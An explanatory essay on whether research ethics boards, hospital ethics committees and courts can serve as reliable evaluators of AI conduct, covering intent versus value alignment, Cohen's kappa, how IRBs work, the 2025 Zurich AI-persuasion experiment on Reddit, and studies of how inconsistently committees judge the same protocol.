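# Research ethics boards, hospital ethics committees and courts as precedents for judging AI conduct

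## What a value evaluator is and how to test one

A value evaluator is a person or body that judges whether conduct is acceptable by some moral or social standard. Most countries have several kinds. A research ethics board reviews the written plan, or protocol, for a study on people and must approve it before the study starts. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB), and the British call it a research ethics committee. A hospital ethics committee advises on, and in some places decides, disputed questions of patient care, such as whether doctors should keep treating someone who is dying. Courts give verdicts of this sort when they choose a sentence or rule on what was reasonable, and through judicial review they can set aside laws or official decisions that breach higher law. Some verdicts are binding, while others are advisory, meaning that people may ignore them.

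These institutions are relevant to AI because AI systems increasingly act on their own, and somebody has to judge whether their actions are acceptable. *Governing AI-driven health research* (2021) describes how people who want oversight of health studies that use AI are already turning to IRBs as a familiar model. There is also an argument, pieced together from several strands of AI safety research, that nobody can judge values in the way developers would need, so developers should aim for something easier to check.

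### Intent alignment and value alignment

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people want, though researchers disagree about which wants should count. Under intent alignment, as Christiano (2018) defines it in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, an AI is aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the AI's motive, so an aligned AI can still fail to do what H wants. In Christiano's example, an AI goes to the shop to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned. He would also count it as aligned if it made a moral mistake, because he set aside the problem of "figuring out which thing is right".

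Value alignment is the aim of building AI whose conduct fits human values, regardless of what a particular operator wants. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possible targets for alignment: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and values. Under the last, the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it.

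The two aims conflict when an operator wants something harmful, because a system that only follows intentions will help. Gabriel argues for limiting the role of intentions however well an AI follows them, since people's intentions can be irrational, misinformed or unethical. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) similarly argues that most alignment research avoids the question of values by aiming at operator intent, and that following intent blindly can do harm as a by-product. A forum post on existential risk from advanced AI, *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, goes further, arguing that solving intent alignment alone might raise the risk and that the goal should be alignment with values a society has chosen democratically.

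### The argument that values lack an evaluator

The case for intentions as a more workable goal than goodness is that developers need a goal they can check. An operator can look at what a system did and say whether it was what they had in mind, but, the argument goes, nobody can say with authority whether it was good.

The steps of this argument come from different writers, some of whom would not accept its conclusion. The idea of the operator as checker is clearest in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). They proposed training a "reward model" on a user's feedback about a system's behaviour, so that it learns what the user intends, and then training the system to score well on that model. They assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. But they considered only one system and one user.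 They left out the questions of whose preferences should count and how to trade them off, "despite their obvious importance", and they never claimed that values are impossible to check.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) is the nearest source for the claim that nobody has authority over values. A benchmark is a set of test cases with a scoring method, and it needs a ground truth, meaning answers that count as right. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that ethics has none that researchers may take for granted. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash involving a driverless car. A developer could score a car by how closely its choices match the average player's. LaCroix and Luccioni object that this would measure agreement with the players, and that what people say they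 would do does not establish what anyone ought to do. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral facts exist, and even if they exist, no data set covers all the rare situations a system may meet. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that researchers should talk about values and say openly whose values they mean, but not that intentions are a better goal.

Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) comes closest to the whole argument. He wants a system that follows its operator's instructions as the operator meant them and checks before doing anything consequential, much as a good employee would. Developers could then launch it without first solving ethics, and people could work out what they want as they go. He thinks aligning AGI with values is harder because nobody knows how to specify them precisely enough. He does not make the separate claim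 that nobody is fit to judge them. He also thinks that pausing development would probably be wiser than either course, and in a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he was less confident that instruction-following would be easy.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They acknowledge that clear rules "make violations easier to identify" and that relying on judgment sacrifices some "evaluability", but they generally favour judgment because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw.

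The step about operators is weaker than it looks. An operator who gets apples can say that they wanted oranges, but this does not settle whether the system was aligned, because on Christiano's definition alignment depends on what the system was trying to do. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) points out that asking the system would not settle it either, because people would not know whether to trust the answer. The operator's intention is also hard to establish. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that an intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the person would have endorsed, and that nobody can observe it directly. Because people can easily reconstruct an intention afterwards, almost any bad result can later pass for "unintended" unless someone fixes the intention beforehand.

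Values are not always harder to check than intentions. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) describes a kind of "driver's test", a small number of questions that a person could use to verify that a robot shares their values. In this case the person is the authority on their own values, just as an operator is on their own intentions. This suggests that values are hard to check mainly because many people hold them and differ.

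### What it could mean for values to have an evaluator

One reply is that institutions judge such questions every working day. Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, cites such institutions in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) to argue that AI should comply with a detailed specification rather than reason from human welfare. He points out that countries run on hundreds of thousands of pages of law, with courts to resolve contradictions. Where the specification is unclear, he wants the AI to do what people would find reasonable, which could be defined as what a jury or a panel of lay judges would accept. So even his alternative to value alignment relies on a value evaluator to fill the gaps, though he prefers ordinary people to experts in ethics, who in his experience have no advantage in moral matters.

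The reply shows less than it seems to, because "values have an evaluator" can mean three things. It may mean only that some body gives verdicts that people treat as settling the matter. Values plainly have an evaluator in this sense, since a court's judgment ends a case even though the court has no answer key.

It may also mean that the verdicts are reproducible, that is, another panel given the same case would decide the same way. Anyone who uses verdicts to train or certify an AI system needs at least this, because otherwise the result depends on which panel heard the case. Researchers can test reproducibility by giving the same case to several panels.

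Or it may mean that the verdicts are correct, which is different from mere agreement. Barak gives the example of John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery, and the other abolitionists. People now recognise them as morally right, but they were a minority then, so an AI that took the typical person as its measure could never have sided with them. A dozen juries of the time might have condemned them with perfect consistency and still been wrong. Barak accepts this limitation and wants humans to decide when to change the rules or break them.

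Gabriel argues that developers can in practice only align AI with beliefs about value, so he would not require correctness. He sees the task as finding a fair way to choose principles when people reasonably disagree. Großmann replies that this replaces the search for the right values with a search for a fair process. The change is still useful because people can inspect a process. They can see who sits on a panel, who pays its members and what happens when it makes a mistake.

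### Four tests

The argument about AI depends on how well existing evaluators perform. Four tests help measure this: reliability, validity, independence from those they judge, and correction of mistakes.

Reliability is how consistently different evaluators, or one evaluator at different times, give the same verdict on the same case. Validity is how closely verdicts track what the evaluator exists to detect or protect. Noise is roughly a failure of reliability, and bias a failure of validity. Suppose five research boards read the same protocol, and its consent form hides a serious risk from the volunteers. If two boards demand a new form and three approve it, their disagreement is noise, which researchers on criminal sentencing divide further by source. If all five approve it because their members are scientists long used to such forms, they share an error in one direction, which is bias.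 A reliability study would miss this bias because the boards agree perfectly, though it would detect the noise in the first case.

Poor reliability limits validity where a case has one right answer under the standard in force. If two boards disagree about such a protocol, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 15% of protocols, their error rates add up to at least 15%, or an average of at least 7.5% each. Where the standard leaves room for reasonable people to differ, this limit disappears, but we can no longer expect a verdict to depend mainly on the conduct rather than on who sat on the panel.

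Validity is much harder to measure directly. Leike and colleagues assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it, but they note that this may not hold for yes-or-no questions. An approval is a yes-or-no answer, so a second board would more or less have to review the protocol again to check it. Leike and colleagues expect checking to be easier than answering once the answer comes with an explanation, which is a practical reason for wanting evaluators to give reasons. One can also count the volunteers harmed in approved studies, but a volunteer may come to harm in a study that any careful board would have approved. Großmann recalls that negligence law judges an act by what people could have known at the time, and he wants the same for AI. That standard seems right for boards too.

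Because direct evidence of validity is so scarce, the other two tests carry more weight. Independence matters because an evaluator can be captured, even without bribery, and come to serve those who pay it, oversee it or are judged by it, at the expense of those it should protect. LaCroix and Luccioni give the example of a driverless car for which the ethical choice would be to swerve and kill its passenger. Buyers might well prefer a car that always protects the passenger, and the manufacturer would then have a financial reason to call that car the ethical one.

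Correction covers whatever lets an evaluator find and undo its own mistakes, such as appeals, reviews of past decisions and published reasons that outsiders can challenge. It applies both to individual verdicts and to the standard behind them. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), Barak objected that Anthropic's account of rules leaves out one of their main merits, which is that people can debate them, decide on them and then follow them even where they disagree. He praised the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, for having an update process and a public record of changes. These features help correct the standard, but someone who has already received a bad verdict needs an appeal.

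### Cohen's kappa

Reliability is the easiest of the four to put a number on, but the obvious number misleads. Two boards that approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if neither has read a page. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a measure that corrects for this, now called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

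Chance agreement is how often two boards would agree if each kept its own approval rate but decided without regard to the case. Kappa is 1 when the boards always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often.

Suppose that two boards each approve 90% of protocols and agree on 85%. By chance both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of protocols and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. With 200 protocols the counts look like this, with the number expected by chance in brackets:

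| | Board B approves | Board B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A approves | 165 (162) | 15 (18) | 180 |
| Board A rejects | 15 (18) | 5 (2) | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The bottom row shows that Board B approved 15 of the 20 protocols Board A rejected. A researcher whose study Board A turned down would therefore have had a three-in-four chance of approval from Board B, which a reader couldn't tell from the 85% agreement figure.

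Kappa depends heavily on how often the boards approve. If each approved half of all protocols and they still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. A kappa from a board that rarely rejects anything is therefore hard to compare with one from a court that splits its cases evenly, so it helps to report the raw agreement and approval rates too. If both boards approve everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa also cannot detect bias, because two boards with the same blind spots could reach a kappa of 1.

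## How a research ethics board decides, and whether it protects participants

The United States has about 2,300 research ethics boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A study on people that uses federal health money or tests a new drug generally cannot start until one of these boards approves it. The boards have had this power for half a century and work from a written list of criteria, but there is very little good evidence about whether their decisions protect participants.

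### Origins

In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama began a study of how syphilis develops. They enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with the disease and some without. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men. In 1969 the Centers for Disease Control convened a panel to review the study, and the panel advised that it should continue. The study went on until the Associated Press reported it in 1972.

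Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required any institution applying for federal health department funding for research on people to set up a board to review that research. SACHRP (2023), the committee that then advised the US health secretary on protecting research participants, traced the idea to guidelines that the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1953, before the scandal. In 1966 the NIH extended its policy to outside institutions it funded.

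The Act also created a national commission to work out the ethical principles behind such reviews. Its Belmont Report of 1979 named three. Respect for persons means honouring people's own decisions and protecting those less able to decide for themselves. Beneficence means keeping harm low and benefits high, and justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. In 1991 the health department and other federal agencies turned these principles into a shared regulation, the Common Rule, which they revised heavily in 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own similar rules for studies of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them.

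### A protocol's route through a board

Suppose a psychiatrist at an American university wants to test a new drug for depression on 200 patients. Half will get the drug and half a placebo, and all must stop taking their current antidepressants two weeks beforehand. She sends the board's office her protocol, the consent form and the advertisement she will use to find patients.

The staff first determine whether the study needs review and, if so, what kind. Some research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the Common Rule does not apply at all to research on data that nobody can readily trace to a person. A team that trains an AI model on hospital records stripped of names may therefore not need a board's approval, even though AI is making it easier to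 identify the patients.

One experienced member can often review a study alone if it carries only minimal risk, meaning no more than people face in daily life or at a routine check-up. That member may approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board may refuse it. The psychiatrist's study goes to the full board because it involves an experimental drug and more than minimal risk.

Before the members see the protocol, the staff check it and send it back if something is missing. This stage can take a while, partly because of the researchers. Rachel Lally, who oversees research compliance at Penn State University, said at a federal webinar in October 2024 that her staff had shortened their own turnaround but then found that researchers had begun taking longer over theirs. The webinar's record is OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*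 (2024). OHRP is the Office for Human Research Protections, the part of the health department that enforces the Common Rule.

A board must have at least five members from varied backgrounds. They must include a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, though the last two can be the same person. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer questions about it but may not take part in the decision. The board can make decisions at a meeting only if a majority of its members are present, including a non-scientist.

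The board may approve the study only if it finds that the study meets all the criteria in section 46.111 of the Common Rule. The main ones are:

- The design is sound and exposes participants to no unnecessary risk.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of participants is fair.
- The researchers will ask participants, or their legal representatives, for informed consent and will document it.
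- Where appropriate, the researchers will monitor the data to keep participants safe.
- Where appropriate, they will protect participants' privacy and keep the data confidential.

People who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children and prisoners, need extra safeguards. The board can waive consent if the study carries only minimal risk, the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research could not practicably be done without the waiver.

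Deciding what counts as "reasonable" takes most of the value judgment. Two weeks without medication could bring some patients' depression back, and a few might become suicidal, while the benefit goes largely to future patients. The regulation contains no formula for weighing the risks against the benefit, but under it the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the study's results, such as effects on public policy, among the risks.

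In practice, boards discuss less than this list covers. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 protocol reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits, and in 21% of the reviews of riskier studies nobody raised ways to reduce the risk. Members may have considered these points when they read the papers at home, but an outsider would have no way to examine how they weighed the risks.

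The members then vote, and a majority of those present decides whether to approve the study, refuse it or require changes. In the psychiatrist's case, they might ask her to exclude anyone who has recently attempted suicide, to call every patient during the two weeks without medication and to describe the risk of relapse more plainly in the consent form.

Once she has made these changes, she can start enrolling patients. She must report unexpected problems to the board and get its approval before changing the protocol, except in an emergency. The board reviews a study like hers again at least once a year and can suspend it. The 2017 revision ended yearly reviews for many minimal-risk studies to save boards and researchers work.

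### Who can overrule a board

Under the Common Rule, the university's president, like any other official of the institution, could stop the psychiatrist's study after the board had approved it but could not let it go ahead without the board's approval. When a board refuses a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond, in person or in writing. The regulation does not provide for an appeal to a higher body. In one narrow exception, a board that cannot approve a study on children under the ordinary rules may refer it to the health secretary, who can allow it after consulting experts and the public.

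Federal officials can also intervene after a board has approved a study. In 2021 OHRP received a report that a participant in a study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. The study was testing a treatment for depression and reduced mobility. According to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, OHRP found problems well beyond that study, including failures in how the institute's ethics board reviewed proposals. The compliance division's then director estimated that the inquiry took up 60–70% of the division's time.

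When an ethics board wrongly approves a study, the mistake can be discovered and investigated, though often only after someone has been hurt. A wrong refusal is harder to detect, because the study never happens and nobody learns what it would have found. The Common Rule gives participants no appeal in either case.

### Local precedent

With criteria this loose, a board needs another way to keep its decisions consistent. Laura Stark, who studies medicine and society at Vanderbilt University, observed three boards and interviewed their members and a national sample of board chairs for her book *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). She found that boards rely heavily on local precedents, her term for a board's own earlier decisions about similar studies. She borrowed the idea from English common law, in which past judgments strongly influence new ones.

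The psychiatrist's board might remember another team that took patients off their medication three years earlier. If the board let that team proceed on condition that it phoned patients every week, members will probably ask the psychiatrist to do the same. They can follow the earlier case without agreeing on a principle for how much risk of relapse the knowledge is worth.

Stark also looked at how board members justify their opinions to one another. A member may appeal to professional training, knowledge of the neighbourhood or personal experience, such as having cared for a sick relative. Stark calls these justifications "warrants", and their effect depends on whether the other members take them seriously. For example, if a doctor calls two weeks without medication routine but a lay member remembers how it harmed her brother, the board's decision may depend on whose warrant the others give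 more weight.

Stark uses local precedent to defend boards against the charge that they are arbitrary. Two boards that decide differently on the same protocol may each be following their own past decisions. This is a fair defence of the individual board, but it does not help a researcher who needs approval from both. Precedent makes a board's decisions more reliable over time but not more valid, because members who follow a bad first decision will repeat the mistake. Courts publish their precedents, so lawyers elsewhere can challenge them, whereas a board's precedents survive mostly in its files and its members' memories. Stark notes that these precedents may change or become more fixed as members and staff change.

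### The missing evidence that review works

GAO found in 2023 that neither OHRP nor the FDA had ever assessed how well reviews protect participants. The agencies' inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations, and they reach few boards in any year. GAO also found, from four published reviews and interviews with experts and officials, that no validated measure of protection existed. Protection is hard to measure partly because a board is only one safeguard among several, so a trial may go well because of a careful doctor or badly because a nurse misread a dose.

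Officials had known about the gap since at least 1998, when the health department's inspector general recommended work on performance measures. A presidential commission called for something similar in 2011. While revising the Common Rule, federal agencies considered a central database of adverse events (medical problems that arise during studies), which might have allowed comparisons between boards. They dropped the plan, partly because many commenters doubted that data from such different studies would support general conclusions.

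*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011), one of the four reviews behind GAO's finding, found 43 empirical studies of American boards. These studies examined who sat on boards, how long ethics reviews took and how much decisions varied, but Abbott and Grady concluded that researchers still needed to learn what a good ethics review is and how effectively boards protect people. Another of the four, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015), covered 198 papers. About three-quarters examined administrative processes, about half reported board members' views, and only seven studied research participants.

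GAO recommended that the health department bring people together to find a measure. The webinar of October 2024 was the culmination of that effort, and its speakers discussed four candidates:

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after approval | Auditors check whether researchers follow the approved protocol and the rules | A team can follow a bad protocol faithfully |
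| Accreditation and peer review | Outside professionals inspect a board's policies, interview its staff and may watch it meet | Reviewers see the board's procedures but not what happens to participants |
| Participants' experience | Researchers ask participants whether the study harmed them or how it treated them | Much of what happens to participants is beyond the board's control |
| Quality of deliberation | Observers study how members argue and reach decisions | Nobody has yet established how to score it |

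The evidence for accreditation is thin. Nichelle Cobb, an adviser to the main American accrediting body, reported a 2021 survey in which about 73% of respondents thought accreditation strengthened the protection of participants. The respondents were 103 of the 253 administrators contacted, and all worked at organisations that were already accredited. They may be right, but they may also have favoured accreditation because their organisations had put time and money into getting it.

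Luke Gelinas, a senior chair at the commercial review company Advarra, objected to judging boards by harm to participants. He argued that this could unfairly count against a good board when participants suffered harm it could not have foreseen, and could make a bad board look effective if its participants happened to escape harm.

Gelinas's objection rules out judging a board by a handful of bad outcomes. Suppose a trial has a 5% chance of seriously harming someone if it is reviewed carefully and a 10% chance if it is reviewed carelessly. If two boards each approve 20 trials, the careful one has a 64% chance of seeing at least one serious harm, and the careless one has a 12% chance of seeing none. The objection is weaker against pooled statistics. The difference between the boards would become clear over thousands of trials, but only if someone could adjust for one board handling cancer drugs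 and another mostly questionnaires. Gelinas himself suggested asking whether adverse events were more frequent than one would expect.

His main proposal was to judge a board by whether the information it had at the time justified concluding that the planned study met the criteria. This resembles the negligence standard that Großmann wants for AI, and it is fairer than counting harms. But somebody has to decide whether the board was justified, and that person may be no better placed to judge than the board was.

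Experts disagreed about whether the boards that approved the SUPPORT trial's consent forms had made a mistake, even though they knew the trial's results. From 2005 its researchers assigned about 1,300 premature babies to a higher or a lower target range for oxygen, both within what doctors already used. More babies in the lower range died, and more of the survivors in the higher range developed a serious eye disease. In 2013 OHRP concluded that these risks were reasonably foreseeable and that the consent forms had not described them properly. Leading NIH officials and many bioethicists publicly rejected that conclusion, while other bioethicists supported it. OHRP put its enforcement on hold until it could explain what "reasonably foreseeable" means. It published draft guidance in 2014 but, according to GAO, had still not finished it by January 2023.

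### Scientific merit

Some mistakes should be easier to identify, such as a trial whose design cannot answer its question. Such a trial exposes people to risk for nothing, however much one values knowledge. The criteria cover this by requiring a sound design and risks that are reasonable given the importance of what researchers will learn.

*Flying Blind* (Shum, Hey and colleagues, 2024) examined whether boards have instructions for judging scientific merit. The study collected procedure manuals, checklists and protocol templates from the boards of 35 non-profit American institutions and searched them for words related to 15 aspects of a good trial. The test was generous, since a single mention counted. Almost all the materials mentioned study design, but only 53% mentioned blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives the real treatment) or its absence. Only 10% contained a word related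 to confounders (other differences between the groups that might explain the result).

These gaps matter in a case like the psychiatrist's. Depressed patients often improve simply because they expect to, so if side effects reveal who is taking the drug, her trial could make a useless drug look effective. A board that has never been told to ask about blinding might miss this problem.

Shum and colleagues read documents and did not watch meetings, so their study is limited evidence of how boards decide. A board with an experienced statistician may need no written instructions, and many institutions have a separate committee for scientific review. But the result fits earlier interviews that Shum and colleagues cite, in which some members admitted to ignoring scientific merit and others felt unqualified to judge it. Holly Taylor, the NIH bioethicist who moderated the webinar, also doubted that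 every board has the expertise.

### Deterrence and delay

Defenders of boards can argue that researchers who know a committee will read their plans may abandon the worst ideas and add safeguards to the rest before they submit anything. If so, a board that refuses almost nothing may still protect participants, and all these studies miss that benefit.

Review probably deters some bad research from being proposed, but this makes the boards' record almost impossible to interpret. A low refusal rate could mean that boards deter bad research or that they approve it. Telling these apart would require comparing similar research with and without review, which is difficult because abandoned proposals leave few records.

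Critics argue that boards also do harm that nobody counts. *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), by the physician and lawyer Simon Whitney, argues that excessive review slows medical research and that people die as a result. If a new treatment will save 4,000 people a year and review delays it by three months, about 1,000 people die who would otherwise have lived, and they never learn that a board was involved. Board members have good reason to be too cautious, because they may face investigators and newspapers if they approve a lethal study, but only a researcher's complaints if they delay a life-saving one.

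It is unclear how many deaths ethics review causes by delaying research. Most trials do not lead to a treatment that saves thousands of lives, and review may overlap with other work, such as raising money or preparing hospitals, that would have taken as long anyway. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a 2011 review of the evidence, concluded that boards do burden research but that the data were too limited to estimate how much. The one clear exception was research at several sites, where separate local reviews were likely to be burdensome. Nobody has the figures to tell whether boards prevent more deaths than they cause.

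### Federal oversight since 2024

The search for a measure seems to have stalled after the webinar. In May 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation on effectiveness as partly addressed, and its latest entry on that recommendation was from June 2024. The report's other three recommendations were also still open.

In 2025 the US government dismantled part of the system that would have studied how well ethics boards work. SACHRP had advised in 2023 that the existing checks on boards, such as inspections and accreditation, were only proxies for effectiveness, and it wanted grants for research into better ones. The health department dissolved the committee effective 31 March 2025, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee* page. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that OHRP shrank to about ten staff that spring. GAO had counted about 21 a few years earlier and already thought the office inspected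 very few boards. In July the department also removed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, after six months in the post. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had just arranged for another department to fund someone to study parts of the revised Common Rule.

Former members of SACHRP have carried on as a private committee. Its first project concerns lighter oversight for minimal-risk research that the Common Rule does not cover, according to JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP—Tackles Oversight*. The limits of the Common Rule matter more because of a change that OHRP set out in 2026. American institutions could previously promise the government that they would apply the rule to all their research on people, whoever paid for it. The training organisation CITI Program explains that the new form removes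 this option. Institutions can still hold privately funded studies to the same standard, but OHRP will no longer oversee that commitment. The FDA proposed in 2022 to bring its own rules closer to the Common Rule, but had not finalised the proposal as of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A Swiss case from 2025 involved both AI and a committee without the power to refuse a study. In April, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, announced that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on its users. Over several months the researchers had posted more than 1,700 comments written by AI models, to test whether AI could change people's minds. The accounts looked like those of ordinary people. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma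 counsellor and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first used the earlier posts of the person it was answering to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers had not asked its users or moderators for permission.

According to the university, the ethics committee of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences warned the researchers beforehand that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised them to justify their approach better, to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers went ahead and broke those rules. They argued that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

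The committee could not have stopped the researchers, because its opinions were recommendations without legal force. Swiss law requires binding approval for research on human diseases and the workings of the body, which does not include an experiment on online persuasion. The moderators also reported that the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to arguments tailored to individual users without going back to the committee. An American researcher under the Common Rule would have needed approval for such a change.

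When the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that the findings were too important to suppress. The researchers decided not to publish after a public outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit. The university announced that the committee intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments began, but the committee's opinions remained non-binding.

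The committee's advice was sound, and if it had been binding, it would have prevented the breach of the forum's rules. An American board might not have refused the study, however. The researchers could have asked it to waive consent, and their claim that the experiment would not work if users knew about it is relevant to one of the three conditions for a waiver. The other two are that the risk is minimal and that the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. The university thought the risk was minimal, but someone who had confided in a fictitious rape victim might disagree, and a board could have decided either way. People may worry most that others could use the experiment's results to manipulate the public, but the board would have had to disregard this because the Common Rule does not let boards count such long-range effects.

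## What happens when different boards review the same protocol

An American board could have decided the Zurich case either way, but a single case doesn't show how often boards differ. Few researchers have measured this by giving one protocol to several boards, and the best-known experiment concerns animal research.

### Animal research committees

An animal research committee reviews experiments on animals, much as a research ethics board reviews studies on people. Americans call it an institutional animal care and use committee, or IACUC. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, recruited a random sample of 50 such committees. Each sent in three animal behaviour protocols it had recently reviewed, and another committee in the sample then reviewed them, giving two verdicts on each of 150 protocols.

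The approval decisions were statistically unrelated, so knowing the first committee's decision didn't help predict the second's. When one committee disapproved of a protocol, the other usually approved it. Committees could approve a protocol as written, approve it with conditions, defer the decision until they had more information, or reject it. According to *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a 2001 notice of the experiment in the journal *Animal Welfare*, agreement was no better than chance however severe the procedures were.

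The original committees' high approval rate may explain part of this result. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the committees in the experiment had approved 98% of their own protocols. If that rate applies to the 150 protocols, the original committees had rejected only about three. They were therefore bound to have approved almost any protocol that a second committee rejected, and three rejections are too few to show whether committees tend to reject the same protocols. The lack of correlation across all four verdicts is better evidence, since committees could also differ over conditions and deferrals.

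The second committees also tended to be harsher. Plous and Herzog accepted that this might come partly from their method, but found that it did not fully account for the disagreement. The second committees may have been too strict because nothing depended on their verdicts, or the original committees may have been too lenient with their own colleagues. Hansen and colleagues favour the second explanation, though their article is critical of the system and their affiliations include the animal rights group PETA. The reviewers did judge 61% of the protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals, which supports this explanation. If the reviewers were right, the original committees shared a bias towards approval.

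The committees did agree about some things. In *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, Varga (2013) notes that individual ratings in Plous and Herzog's experiment differed significantly on every aspect of the protocols except the pain the animals could expect. Pain was also the only aspect for which the raters had detailed criteria. Varga also describes an earlier study in which Dresser (1989) asked 32 American committees to review four invented protocols. The committees generally agreed that the researchers should do more to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to judge whether the use of animals was justified.

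Detailed criteria may well help raters agree, but pain could also be easier to judge than the value of an experiment. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the criteria to some raters and not to others.

### Three exercises in England

The Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees 67 research ethics committees in England. A few times a year it runs an exercise called Shared Ethical Debate (ShED), in which it sends around 20 of them a real application that has already been reviewed. Each committee discusses the application at a meeting and returns its minutes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises and from a third that a team of medical researchers had organised.

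ShED 19 concerned a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine of the 15 committees gave a provisional opinion, which means the researchers must answer questions or make changes before a final decision. The other six gave an unfavourable opinion. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some committees refused the trial when others only asked for changes.

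In ShED 20, researchers wanted to test whether parents who sleep beside their newborn babies could use a "safer sleep box". Fifteen committees gave provisional opinions and five gave unfavourable ones. The five objected on safety grounds or because the study included vulnerable mothers. Other committees thought the research needed to include these mothers.

The committees in both exercises knew that their verdict would have no effect, and they could not question the researchers. The third exercise was closer to a normal review. Gale and colleagues were planning a trial called WHEAT, which would compare two common ways of managing premature babies' feeds around a blood transfusion. They wanted to enrol babies unless the parents opted out. They presented the trial to 12 committees without revealing that they were studying the committees' responses. A researcher attended six of the meetings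 and spoke to four other committees by phone.

One committee approved the trial outright, one refused it outright and ten asked for written answers. After receiving them, eight of the ten approved the trial and two refused it, making nine approvals and three refusals in total. All three refusing committees considered opt-out consent ethically invalid, and two of them thought it inappropriate for any randomised trial.

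One way to compare these splits is to work out how often two committees drawn at random would agree. If *a* committees give one verdict and *b* give the other, and *n* is the total, then:

chance of agreement = [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

For WHEAT this is (9 × 8 + 3 × 2) / (12 × 11) = 78 / 132, or 59%.

| Exercise | Committees | Verdicts | Chance that two agree | Average consistency score |
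|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShED 19 (herbal medicine) | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% | 0.23 |
| ShED 20 (sleep boxes) | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% | 0.35 |
| WHEAT (premature babies) | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% | 0.32 |

Even if the committees had split as evenly as possible between the two verdicts, any two picked at random would have agreed 45–47% of the time. The committees in ShED 19 therefore disagreed almost as much as they could have.

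These figures probably overstate how much committees disagree about ordinary research. Trace and Kolstoe call the herbal medicine study particularly contentious, and Gale and colleagues deliberately defended several unusual features of their trial. Cohen's kappa isn't useful here because it needs a range of protocols. With only one, we can't tell whether committees distinguish good studies from bad ones.

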